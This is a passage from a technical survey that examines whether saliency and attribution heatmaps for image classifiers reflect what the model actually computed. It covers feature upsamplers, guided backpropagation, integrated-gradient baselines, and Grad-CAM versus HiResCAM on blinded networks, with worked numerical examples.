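*FeatUp* (2024) introduced an approach based on slightly different views of the same picture. FeatUp pads, zooms or flips the photograph and runs the network on each version. It then looks for a single detailed feature map that would explain all the coarse outputs. With *x* for the photograph, *f* for the network, *t* for one of the transformations, *F* for the detailed map and *D* for a learned step that shrinks it, training minimises

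$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left( \frac{1}{2s^2} \left\| f(t(x)) - D(t(F)) \right\|^2 + \log s \right)$$

The first term compares the network's actual output for a transformed photograph with the output predicted from the detailed map. *s* is an estimate of uncertainty, which lets training give less weight to features that can't be matched.

Shifted views contain fine information. Suppose each cell in a row of pixels is the average of 32 detailed values. Shifting the picture by one pixel replaces one value in the average, which changes it by 1/32 of the difference between two values 32 pixels apart. With enough shifts, we could recover all of these differences. But a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels and averages to zero would never show up in any cell. Zoomed views could in principle help reveal such a pattern. In practice, the changes between views are small, and a real network's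 features also vary for other reasons when the picture moves.

*LoftUp* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism, that FeatUp leaves the fine detail under-constrained because it compares maps only at the coarse resolution. Many detailed maps would give almost the same coarse outputs, so the guide strongly influences which one FeatUp produces.

Both variants of FeatUp use the guide. The fast one is a stack of joint bilateral filters in which a small trained network replaces the fixed colour comparison. It learns a general rule from many pictures, but doesn't check its result for a new picture against shifted views of that picture. The slower variant does, because it fits a separate small network to each picture. Seo and colleagues put the time at about 49 seconds per picture.

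The per-image variant also has access to the photograph's edges, because its formula includes each pixel's colour as well as its coordinates, although *FeatUp* lists it in one place as depending only on the network's features. The paper's comparison shows that adding colour greatly improves resolution and fine detail, so the sharpness of these maps can't be credited to the shifted views alone. Some of that improvement may come from faster training, which is another effect of the colour input. Because the small network isn't restricted to averaging, only the training objective stops it from producing values outside the coarse range.

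*FeatUp* also notes that ResNet-50's large receptive fields prevent it from localising objects precisely, yet the enlarged features can reasonably be matched to the correct object. The paper presents this as a strength, and it is one for drawing object outlines. But in an explanation of ResNet-50, the enlarged features would suggest a spatial precision that the network doesn't have.

JAFAR, AnyUp, AnchorUp and PixelUp use more direct checks. Couairon and colleagues shrink a photograph by a factor of 2 to 4 and run the network on both versions. JAFAR then predicts the finer features of the large version from the coarse features of the small one, using the large photograph as a guide. Wimmer and colleagues instead run the network on a crop of the photograph and compare the result with the corresponding part of the enlarged map. A crop a quarter as wide as the photograph gives features on a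 grid four times as fine, with no extra computation.

*AnchorUp* computes the value of *g* that brings the upsampler's output closest to real DINOv3 features. On 200 street photographs that the upsampler had not trained on, the best value was 0.55. It would have been near 0 if the guide's corrections were unrelated to the real detail, so the corrections point, on average, towards detail that the network produces when it receives a larger picture. This is good evidence that picture edges and feature edges often coincide, at least for DINOv3.

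The evidence has two gaps. First, JAFAR and AnchorUp are used at much larger enlargements than they train on. JAFAR trains on enlargements of up to 4 times, but a typical use is from 32 by 32 cells to 448 by 448 pixels, which is 14 times. AnchorUp trains on a factor of 2, and its designers use it at a factor of 16. Training never compares the finest edges with a real output of the network, so they depend on the assumption that a rule learned at small factors still holds at large ones. Second, better scores on pixel-labelling tasks show that the edges match objects, but not that they match what the network computed.

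The other gap is that training rewards a rule that is right on average, while an auditor usually wants to know about one decision. Suppose one classifier relied on a dog's outline and another on the fur inside it, and their coarse maps looked alike. If an upsampler had learned that features usually change at outlines, it would tend to end the heat at the dog's edge in both cases. The crops don't resolve this either, because, as with CAMERAS, they record the network's response to a different input from the one being audited.

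### Borrowing whole shapes

Segmentation tools divide a picture into regions, and some heatmaps take their shapes from those regions. The GraphCut step that Simonyan and colleagues used to locate objects was an early case.

Huang and colleagues bring segmentation into the training of their upsampler, LoftUp. They first enlarge a network's features with bicubic interpolation, a smoother relative of bilinear. They then use the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, to outline the regions of the photograph. Inside each region *m*, the training target is a mixture of the region's average and the original features:

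$$F_{\text{target}} = 0.8\,\overline{F}_m + 0.2\,F$$

Suppose a CAM has a heat of 0.8 over a dog's head, 0.2 over an equally large body and 0.1 over the background, and that one region covers the whole dog. The average heat in that region is 0.5. The target gives this average a weight of 0.8 and the original heat a weight of 0.2, so the head gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the body gets 0.44. The difference between head and body shrinks from 0.6 to 0.12, and the difference between body and background grows from 0.1 to 0.34, so a map that showed reliance on the head now highlights the whole dog.

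LoftUp has learned to imitate these targets, though its output won't follow the formula exactly because it doesn't receive the regions when it processes a new picture. A second training stage, in which LoftUp learns from its own more detailed output on enlarged crops, applies the same averaging again. Wimmer and colleagues argue that this training smooths features too much within each object, and they blame it for LoftUp's weaker results in estimating surface orientation. Huang and colleagues found improvements on that task in their own tests, which used a different dataset. Regardless of this disagreement, the target removes four-fifths of any contrast inside a region.

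Other methods apply segmentation to attributions directly. SAM-Sode, from May 2026, refines attributions with SAM 3, a newer member of the Segment Anything family. XRAI, an earlier method introduced by Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues in 2019, computes an attribution for every pixel and separately divides the photograph into overlapping regions of various sizes. It then adds regions to the map one at a time, starting with those with the highest average attribution. If 100 strongly attributed pixels lie in a region of 1,000 pixels, the map shows the full region at a tenth of their strength. The regions' ranking depends on the model, but their outlines come from the colours of the photograph.

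Averaging attributions over a region can be worthwhile, because pixel-level attributions are often so noisy that the average is more reliable than any single value in the region. But it would be a mistake to read the region's outline as a finding about the model.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, uses segmentation differently. It divides the photograph into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. It then hides random combinations of them, runs the model on each altered picture, and fits a simple linear formula that predicts the model's score based on which superpixels were visible. Each superpixel's weight in the formula becomes its heat. Because the model was run on pictures with those exact regions hidden, a high weight is evidence that something in the superpixel affected the score.

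LIME hides each superpixel as a whole, so it can't distinguish a model that used all of a superpixel from one that used a single corner. If the important detail lies across the border between two superpixels, LIME divides the credit between them and colours both in full. A different segmentation of the same photograph would give the heatmap different outlines, even though the model had not changed.

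## Why do some methods redraw the picture without refinement?

Some heatmaps show sharp edges from the photograph even though no refinement step used the photograph. The edges come from the attribution formula. Some formulas change the rules for computing a gradient, and others multiply the gradient by the pixel values.

### Altering the backward pass

To compute a gradient map, we pass a signal from the class score back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues used ordinary backpropagation, which passes the signal through a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, because a tiny change to a negative input would not affect the ReLU's output.

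Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to show which pattern in a photograph had activated a particular neuron. They reasoned that because a ReLU's outputs are never negative, a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. Their method, DeconvNet, ignores the ReLU's input and blocks the signal passed back through the network wherever that signal is negative.

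Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules. Their method, guided backpropagation, passes a signal only where both the signal and the ReLU's input are positive. Four ReLUs are enough to show the differences:

| ReLU's input | Signal arriving from above | Ordinary | DeconvNet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
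| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ordinary rule gives the true gradient. In the second row, raising the input would lower the score, but both altered rules erase that information. In the third row, DeconvNet passes a strong signal through a ReLU that was off.

The altered rules produce much cleaner pictures than the gradient. Zeiler and Fergus noted that a DeconvNet reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original photograph, and they believed it showed the structures that had activated the neuron. As a check, they slid a grey square across some photographs. The feature map's response dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction. This is good evidence that the reconstruction is in the right place, but a grey square is too coarse to test the reconstruction's fine detail.

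### How random filters rebuild a photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) offers another reason for the clean pictures. It proves that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input photograph even in an untrained network with random weights.

The proof starts with a small network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a final layer of class weights. With *y*ⱼ for a patch of the photograph, *w*ᵢ for a filter (one of the small grids of weights) and *V*ᵢⱼ for the weight that connects the filter's response at that patch to the class, the score is

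$$S = \sum_{i,j} V_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j)$$

Guided backpropagation then assigns to patch *j* the signal

$$G_j = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(V_{ij})\; w_i\; [\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,]$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. This is a weighted sum of filters, so we might expect random filters to give noise.

A toy case shows how a method can redraw its input. Suppose a patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), and the layer has many filters of each of four kinds, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter has a random class weight of +1 or −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, so the bracket removes the other two kinds. The remaining filters average to (1, 0), which is the patch itself. For a patch of (0, 1), the bracket keeps (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 1).

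Each of the other methods lacks one of the two ingredients. Ordinary backpropagation keeps the right filters, but half of them have a weight of −1, so the copies of the patch cancel out and leave noise. DeconvNet removes the negative weights with what Nie and colleagues call a backward ReLU. But it doesn't use the bracket, so it averages all four kinds of filter, which also cancel out.

In the proof, the weights are Gaussian, so the filters point in every direction and can copy any patch. The parts of the filters at right angles to the patch cancel, and the average that remains is

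$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_i\,[\,w_i \cdot y_j > 0\,]\,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\|y_j\|}$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖*y*ⱼ‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. Adding up the patches in their original positions gives the photograph. The class makes no difference, because the positive class weights have the same average for every class.

The proof assumes a very large number of filters whose weights are independent and Gaussian with a mean of zero. It also treats all patches as having the same length and ignores the borders of the photograph. Dropping the equal-length assumption would mostly change the relative brightness of the patches, so I would still expect recognisable edges.

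The number of filters needed for an error of ε grows roughly as *p*/ε², where *p* is the number of values each filter covers. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours, *p* is 27, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand filters would keep the error below 0.1. If each neuron were connected to an entire 224 by 224 photograph, *p* would be 150,528, and the number needed would be more than 5,000 times larger. The local connections of convolutional networks matter because they keep *p* small. In the experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer copy than a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons, even though the researchers had shrunk the photograph for the fully connected layer.

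DeconvNet can also copy the photograph if the network has max-pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small window, and on the way back it sends the signal only to the position that supplied that value. Since ReLU outputs are never negative, the largest value usually comes from a ReLU that was on. Max-pooling therefore roughly replaces the missing bracket, but imperfectly, because a window may contain only zeros, or several positive values of which only one gets the signal. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfection causes the odd textures in DeconvNet pictures. Their account also fits an earlier finding by Springenberg and colleagues that, in a network without max-pooling, DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers while guided backpropagation worked well.

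The argument extends to deeper random networks. If the layers are wide enough, the signal that reaches the first layer is again approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so the same averaging occurs.

### From random to trained networks

Training breaks the proof's assumptions, so Nie and colleagues give a looser argument for trained networks. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and drop out of the picture. Later layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the photograph.

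To explain why the class still has so little effect on the picture, they show that the weights feeding two neurons in a late layer of VGG-16 have almost the same histogram. They infer that all neurons in that layer would produce nearly the same picture. This inference is weak because two neurons can have identical histograms and still give large weights to different features.

In a VGG-16 network with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine detail of a cat photograph, while the gradient map was noise. In the trained network, the two methods reproduced only part of the photograph, but nearly the same part for every class tested. Across 10,000 photographs, switching between two randomly chosen classes changed the gradient map far more than it changed the guided backpropagation or DeconvNet pictures. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very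 slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two pictures hardly changed.

In a trained network, the guided backpropagation picture does depend on what the convolutional layers detect. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the first layer upwards and left the rest random. Each additional stage of trained convolutional layers removed more of the photograph from the picture, while adding the trained weights of the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. Their conclusion that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions therefore goes a little too far for trained networks. The picture also resembled the output of a simple edge detector that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour from it, except that guided backpropagation removed some of the background.

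An edge in a guided backpropagation picture is some evidence that the network's filters responded to that edge, but very little evidence that the edge affected the class score. A later section covers randomisation tests of the method, which have led to a separate dispute.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues tried to keep the clean pictures while making them depend on the class. Their method, RectGrad, passes a signal through a ReLU only if the signal multiplied by the ReLU's output exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each layer. They argue that the recovery proof doesn't apply to RectGrad, because this product isn't Gaussian and the threshold varies.

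But a method can fall outside the assumptions of a proof and still copy the photograph. At thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles, RectGrad's maps resembled guided backpropagation multiplied by the photograph. The researchers inferred that the maps would highlight important regions instead of reconstructing the input only at thresholds above the 80th percentile. At the 98th percentile, the maps responded to changes in the predicted class, which is better evidence for the method than the argument about the proof.

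### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for the cat and the dog in one photograph. Grad-CAM separated the two animals but had little detail. They therefore enlarged the Grad-CAM map with bilinear interpolation and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. With *H* for the enlarged map and *G* for the picture, Guided Grad-CAM is

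$$M(p) = H(p) \times G(p)$$

Suppose *H* is 0.8 across a cat's striped flank, and *G* is 1 along the edges of the stripes and 0.1 between them. Their product is 0.8 on the edges and 0.08 between them. If *H* were only 0.4, the values would be 0.4 and 0.04. The edges are ten times as strong as the areas between them in both cases, and that contrast comes entirely from *G*. Guided Grad-CAM works much like guided upsampling, except that its guide is a partial copy of the photograph.

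For the class "tiger cat", Selvaraju and colleagues write that the combined map identifies important features such as stripes, pointy ears and eyes. Stripes may well matter for that class, but the map would also show them if the network had relied only on the ears, as long as the coarse heatmap covered the flank.

The Grad-CAM paper also reports that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people pick out the stronger of two networks, even when both made the same prediction. The combined maps therefore contain useful information about the network. That information could come from the coarse map, though, so the result does not show that the fine edges influenced the prediction.

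### Multiplying the gradient by the picture

A simpler way to copy the photograph is to multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. For pixel value *x*ᵢ, gradient times input is

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

If the gradient has the same value *g* everywhere, then *A* = *gx*, and the map is the photograph multiplied by a constant.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can redraw the picture even when the gradient changes sign from pixel to pixel. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, and their gradients are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The products are 0.1, −0.1, −0.9 and 0.9. Heatmap software often displays absolute values, which here are the original pixel values. The map therefore has a sharp edge in the middle, although the gradient is equally strong at all four pixels. Real gradients also vary in size, so the map usually looks like a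 noisy version of the photograph.

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) considered gradient-times-input maps a substantial improvement on plain gradient maps. They also proved that a popular alternative, layer-wise relevance propagation, is often equivalent. That method divides the score among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, using rules that don't mention gradients. But in networks made of ReLUs and similar functions, its basic version gives exactly gradient times input if the calculation includes the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. A method can therefore multiply by the pixel values even when its formula doesn't show it.

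### Integrated gradients and black pixels

Gradient times input can badly underestimate a contribution when the score has levelled off, as in Sarpong and Commey's one-variable example.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline *x*′, an input chosen to represent the absence of any signal, and ends at the actual input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives each pixel the score

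$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where *t* measures progress along the path. With a baseline of 0, the formula gives the full increase of 0.993 in that example. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the class scores of the input and the baseline.

For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image as the baseline. The first factor is then *x*ᵢ, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, whatever the value of the integral. Suppose a classifier takes a single pixel and outputs 1 − *x*, which is highest when the pixel is black. The gradient is −1 everywhere. For a black pixel, a black baseline gives (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, which makes the pixel look irrelevant, while a white baseline gives (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, which credits the pixel with the classifier's entire output.

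In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) show example heatmaps from integrated gradients with a zero baseline that mostly fail to highlight dark objects. Sarpong and Commey write that a zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". Which colour disappears depends on how the software prepares the image. If it subtracts the average colour first, zero represents that average, and pixels close to it drop out of the heatmap instead of black ones.

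Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise would also represent the absence of objects, but add that black "may result in cleaner visualizations of 'edge' features". This may be because of the formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates into two factors: the difference between input and baseline, and the accumulated gradients. With a black baseline, the difference is a clean copy of the photograph, while with a noise baseline it is a noisy copy. Black would therefore give cleaner edges even if the scores were no more informative about the network. In one of their figures, Sundararajan and colleagues also scaled the photograph's pixels by the scores, so the photograph's brightness entered those pictures twice.

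Some of the structure in such maps does not come from the photograph. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside lesions and positive scores around their edges. With a black baseline, the first factor (the pixel value minus the baseline) is never negative, so within a single colour channel only the accumulated gradients can change the sign. When the three channels are summed, a change of colour can also change the sign by giving more weight to the positive or negative channels. Still, this change of sign is better evidence about the network than an edge between bright and dark pixels.

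### Other baselines

One remedy is to average the results from several noise baselines. Goh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs by replacing the highest-scoring regions with noise and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. On DenseNet-121, the area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 23.63 for a black baseline, 21.51 for one noise baseline and 21.54 for an average of five. The improvement came from replacing black with noise, and averaging only made the maps smoother. Goh and colleagues also point out that random noise is as unlike the training pictures as a black image is.

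*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for integrated gradients on 500 photographs using DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting pixels in order of their heat. The method scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

The blurred copy did best, but it may well add more of the photograph's edges than a black baseline would, because subtracting a blurred photograph from the original leaves mainly edges. For example, suppose we blur a row of four pixels, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, by averaging each with its neighbours, and the row continues unchanged on both sides. The differences between the original and blurred pixels are 0, −0.27, 0.27 and 0. Multiplying by these differences removes the smooth areas and keeps the edge.

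Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, use real pictures as baselines instead. Their method, expected gradients, averages over baselines *x*′ drawn from the training data and over random positions *t* along each path:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

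Black pixels can now receive a score. In the one-pixel classifier, a black pixel scores 0.5 if the training pictures have an average brightness of 0.5.

The formula still includes the photograph. If the gradient has the constant value *g*, the result is *g* times the difference between the photograph and the average training picture. An average of many varied photographs is nearly featureless, so subtracting it leaves the photograph's edges in place.

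Erion and colleagues found that expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks, but these used synthetic data rather than images. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) finds that expected gradients often overestimate the importance of irrelevant background. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes the method for weighting every baseline equally, however unsuitable for the picture, and notes that no rigorous theory identifies the best baseline for an arbitrary input.

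Goh and colleagues' method, SmoothTaylor, removes the photograph from the first factor. It uses many copies of the photograph with random noise added as baselines, so the difference between input and baseline is only the noise. Because the noise is positive as often as negative, the scores in a linear model would average to zero even for pixels with large weights. SmoothTaylor therefore can't serve as a general measure of contribution.

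### When multiplying by the input is right

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel. Multiplying it by the input is meant to measure how much the pixel's actual value added to the score, which people often want to know. In a linear model without a constant term, each weight multiplied by its input is exactly that amount, and the products add up to the score. If a classifier measured total brightness, the correct contribution map would be the photograph itself, so a map can resemble the photograph and still be faithful.

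For other models, Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. How useful this estimate is depends on what zero means. They also studied a network that reads DNA, with four inputs at each position, one for each possible letter. The input for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, so zero means absence, and the multiplication selects the gradient for the letter that is there. In a photograph, zero is a colour, such as black, which can be part of the object, as in a panda's ears.

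The estimate can be poor even when the question makes sense. The DNA network had to detect two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, and gradient times input missed GATA. Integrated gradients are more reliable here because they account for the full change in score between the baseline and the input. But their result depends on the chosen baseline, which a heatmap doesn't show. Displaying the accumulated gradients next to the finished map would at least let a viewer check whether an edge is present before the multiplication.

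## Can a heatmap highlight what the model cannot see?

Nobody knows for certain which parts of a photograph an ordinary model used, so its heatmap is hard to check. In a blind-region test, researchers build a model that provably cannot use part of its input, then check whether the heatmap highlights that part. Any highlighting there is an error, because changing those pixels cannot alter the model's score. Grad-CAM fails this test, even though it passes the randomisation test.

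### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradient over all positions. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, with values 2 and 3, and the class score depends only on the first cell. If the gradients are 1 and 0, the map's weight is 0.5.

| | Seen cell | Unseen cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 2 | 3 |
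| Gradient of the score | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 3 = 0 |

In the Grad-CAM map, the hottest cell is the one that the network ignores.

HiResCAM is the remedy that Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. It multiplies each value by its own gradient and only then adds up the feature maps:

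$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial F^k_{ij}}\, F^k_{ij}$$

This is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. The multiplication is easier to justify there, because a zero in a feature map usually means that the layer did not detect its pattern.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly what each cell added to the score in networks where a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. Their proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, or maps computed at earlier layers.

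Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe the averaging error more generally. They arrange the gradients in a matrix *G*, with one row per cell and one column per feature map. Grad-CAM replaces *G* with a matrix *W* in which every column is flat. If the values in the feature maps change slightly, by Δ*F*, the score changes by approximately the sum of the products of *G* and Δ*F*. Using *W* instead gives an error of at most

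$$\|G - W\| \times \|\Delta F\|$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares. In the two-cell example, *G* is (1, 0) and *W* is (0.5, 0.5), so the first factor is about 0.71. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM's factor is never smaller than that of the best matrix built from one spatial pattern shared by all the feature maps. The two are equal only if the flat pattern already is the best one. Keeping the whole of *G* gives HiResCAM and a factor of zero. The result compares upper limits on the error, so Grad-CAM may still do well on a particular picture.

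### A network that ignores the bottom of the picture

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) presents a theorem and an experiment on this problem. The theorem concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer that produces the class score. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so roughly the lower half of the picture cannot affect the score. All other weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian with a mean of zero, as they might be before training.

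If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least a positive constant times the length of the image patch there, treated as a vector. This bound also applies in the blind half, so every patch that is not completely black has positive expected heat, whether or not the network can see it.

In this network, Grad-CAM's weight for a feature map is proportional to the sum of the linear layer's remaining weights for that map. That sum is as likely to be negative as positive, so before Grad-CAM's final ReLU, the value at any position averages zero over many random networks. The ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the expected value positive. At a given position in the blind half, about half of these networks would show heat and the rest would show none.

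Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend the assumption of random weights by citing research in which some networks stay close to their initial weights during training. Since that may not hold for a practical classifier, they also trained one. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The top five rows still depended on many pixels lower in the photograph. They traced those connections back and found that the network could not use the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image.

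The blinded network still classified images reasonably well. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, its five highest-scoring classes included the correct one for 87.0 per cent of test pictures, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network without the mask. Its first choice was correct for 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent without the mask. The researchers say the loss was small because most ImageNet photographs have their subject near the centre.

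They then made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same class, one mostly in the blind region. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another, and cropped the results to fit.

Their measure divides the size of the map inside the blind region by the size of the whole map:

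$$\mu = 100 \times \frac{\|\text{heat in the bottom 54 rows}\|}{\|\text{heat in the whole map}\|}$$

The measure squares the heat before adding it up, so a score of 20 doesn't mean that 20 per cent of the heat is in the blind region. A map with the same heat everywhere would score 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
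| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Grad-CAM's score varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. Eigen-CAM, which uses only the network's activations, scored slightly worse than a uniform map would.

The same problem occurs in Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients. Score-CAM runs the network on masked copies of the photograph, and Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and records how far the score falls. Both methods measure the network's behaviour directly, but they then multiply each entire feature map by one number, so an animal in the blind region is highlighted if it activates the same feature maps as the animal above it.

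Enlargement can't explain these scores either. Cell centres in this network are 16 pixels apart, so bilinear interpolation fills the bottom 54 pixel rows using only cells that the researchers had disconnected. The heat in those rows was therefore already in the coarse map before it was enlarged.

### Blank where the network can see

HiResCAM scores perfectly but errs in the opposite direction, leaving blank some parts of the image that the network can see. Its coarse map is zero in all nine disconnected rows. The first of these rows is centred 88 pixels from the top of the image, and the enlarged map is blank from there down. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that this blank area covers 61 per cent of the image, although the network is blind to only 24 per cent.

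The band between these two limits is 82 pixels high and covers 37 per cent of the image. Pixels there can affect the score through the connected cells above, but a HiResCAM map will never show heat on them. Many of them probably have little influence, since a pixel's effect on a cell tends to weaken with distance from the cell's centre. Even so, the blank area does not prove that the network ignored them.

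Grad-CAM assigns heat to cells that contributed nothing. HiResCAM does not, and its error arises only when the software draws each cell over its block of pixels. In A = U(a(f, x), x), Grad-CAM's error is in *a* and HiResCAM's is in *U*. A better formula for the weights would not fix HiResCAM's error, because the coarse map doesn't record which pixels a cell depended on.

### Disconnected pictures

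Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built blind regions in another way. They started from an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and measures how much of the heat for one class falls on the right photograph. The test's weakness is that the network processes the whole grid. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the score for the first dog's breed, so heat on the second dog would be correct.

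Their version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own copy of the classification layers, so the score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three. They put a photograph of the same class as the top-left one in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. They computed 2,000 heatmaps per method. A longer version of the paper, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023), extended the tests to seven convolutional networks.

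Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, but Layer-CAM, which keeps a separate gradient for each position, did not. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the score. RISE hides random parts of the picture and gives more weight to the parts that were visible when the score was high. Its maps were noisy for about half of the grids because, with only 1,000 random masks, some irrelevant pixels happened to be visible when the important ones were.

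Gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients were almost perfect, because the gradient of the score is exactly zero at every disconnected pixel. Guided backpropagation did equally well for the same reason, even though it tends to redraw the photograph. DiFull only detects heat on the wrong photograph, so a method can pass while still copying edges from the right one. Rao and colleagues therefore call a good result necessary but not sufficient.

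They also made layer-wise relevance propagation fail by adding two neurons that both collect the activity of the disconnected photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two cancel, so adding them doesn't change the network's output for any input. But a common variant of the method shares out credit only among positive contributions. If the real evidence contributed 5 and the added neurons contributed 100 and −100, the score would still be 5, but this rule would give 100/105 of the credit, or about 95 per cent, to photographs that have no effect on it. The gradients for those photographs would still be zero, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes, which the extra neurons don't change.

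### From blinded networks to ordinary ones

These tests prove that the methods can highlight something irrelevant, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. In a blinded network, some gradients are exactly zero and others are not, which is an extreme case for a method that averages them. The test pictures also make the error more likely, because the irrelevant animal or photograph belongs to the class that the heatmap is supposed to explain. A patch of grass in the blind region would probably be highlighted less.

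Architecture matters more than either of these. Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet, which average their last feature maps before the final layer. Grad-CAM still failed DiFull on ResNets because DiFull changes the network so that each score averages only a quarter of the grid. The gradient is then zero in the other three quarters, but Grad-CAM's averaging spreads the weight over all four. This failure does not carry over to an ordinary ResNet explained at its last convolutional layer. It could recur at earlier layers, where gradients do vary with position, so Winsor-CAM and other methods that combine Grad-CAM maps from many layers call for caution.

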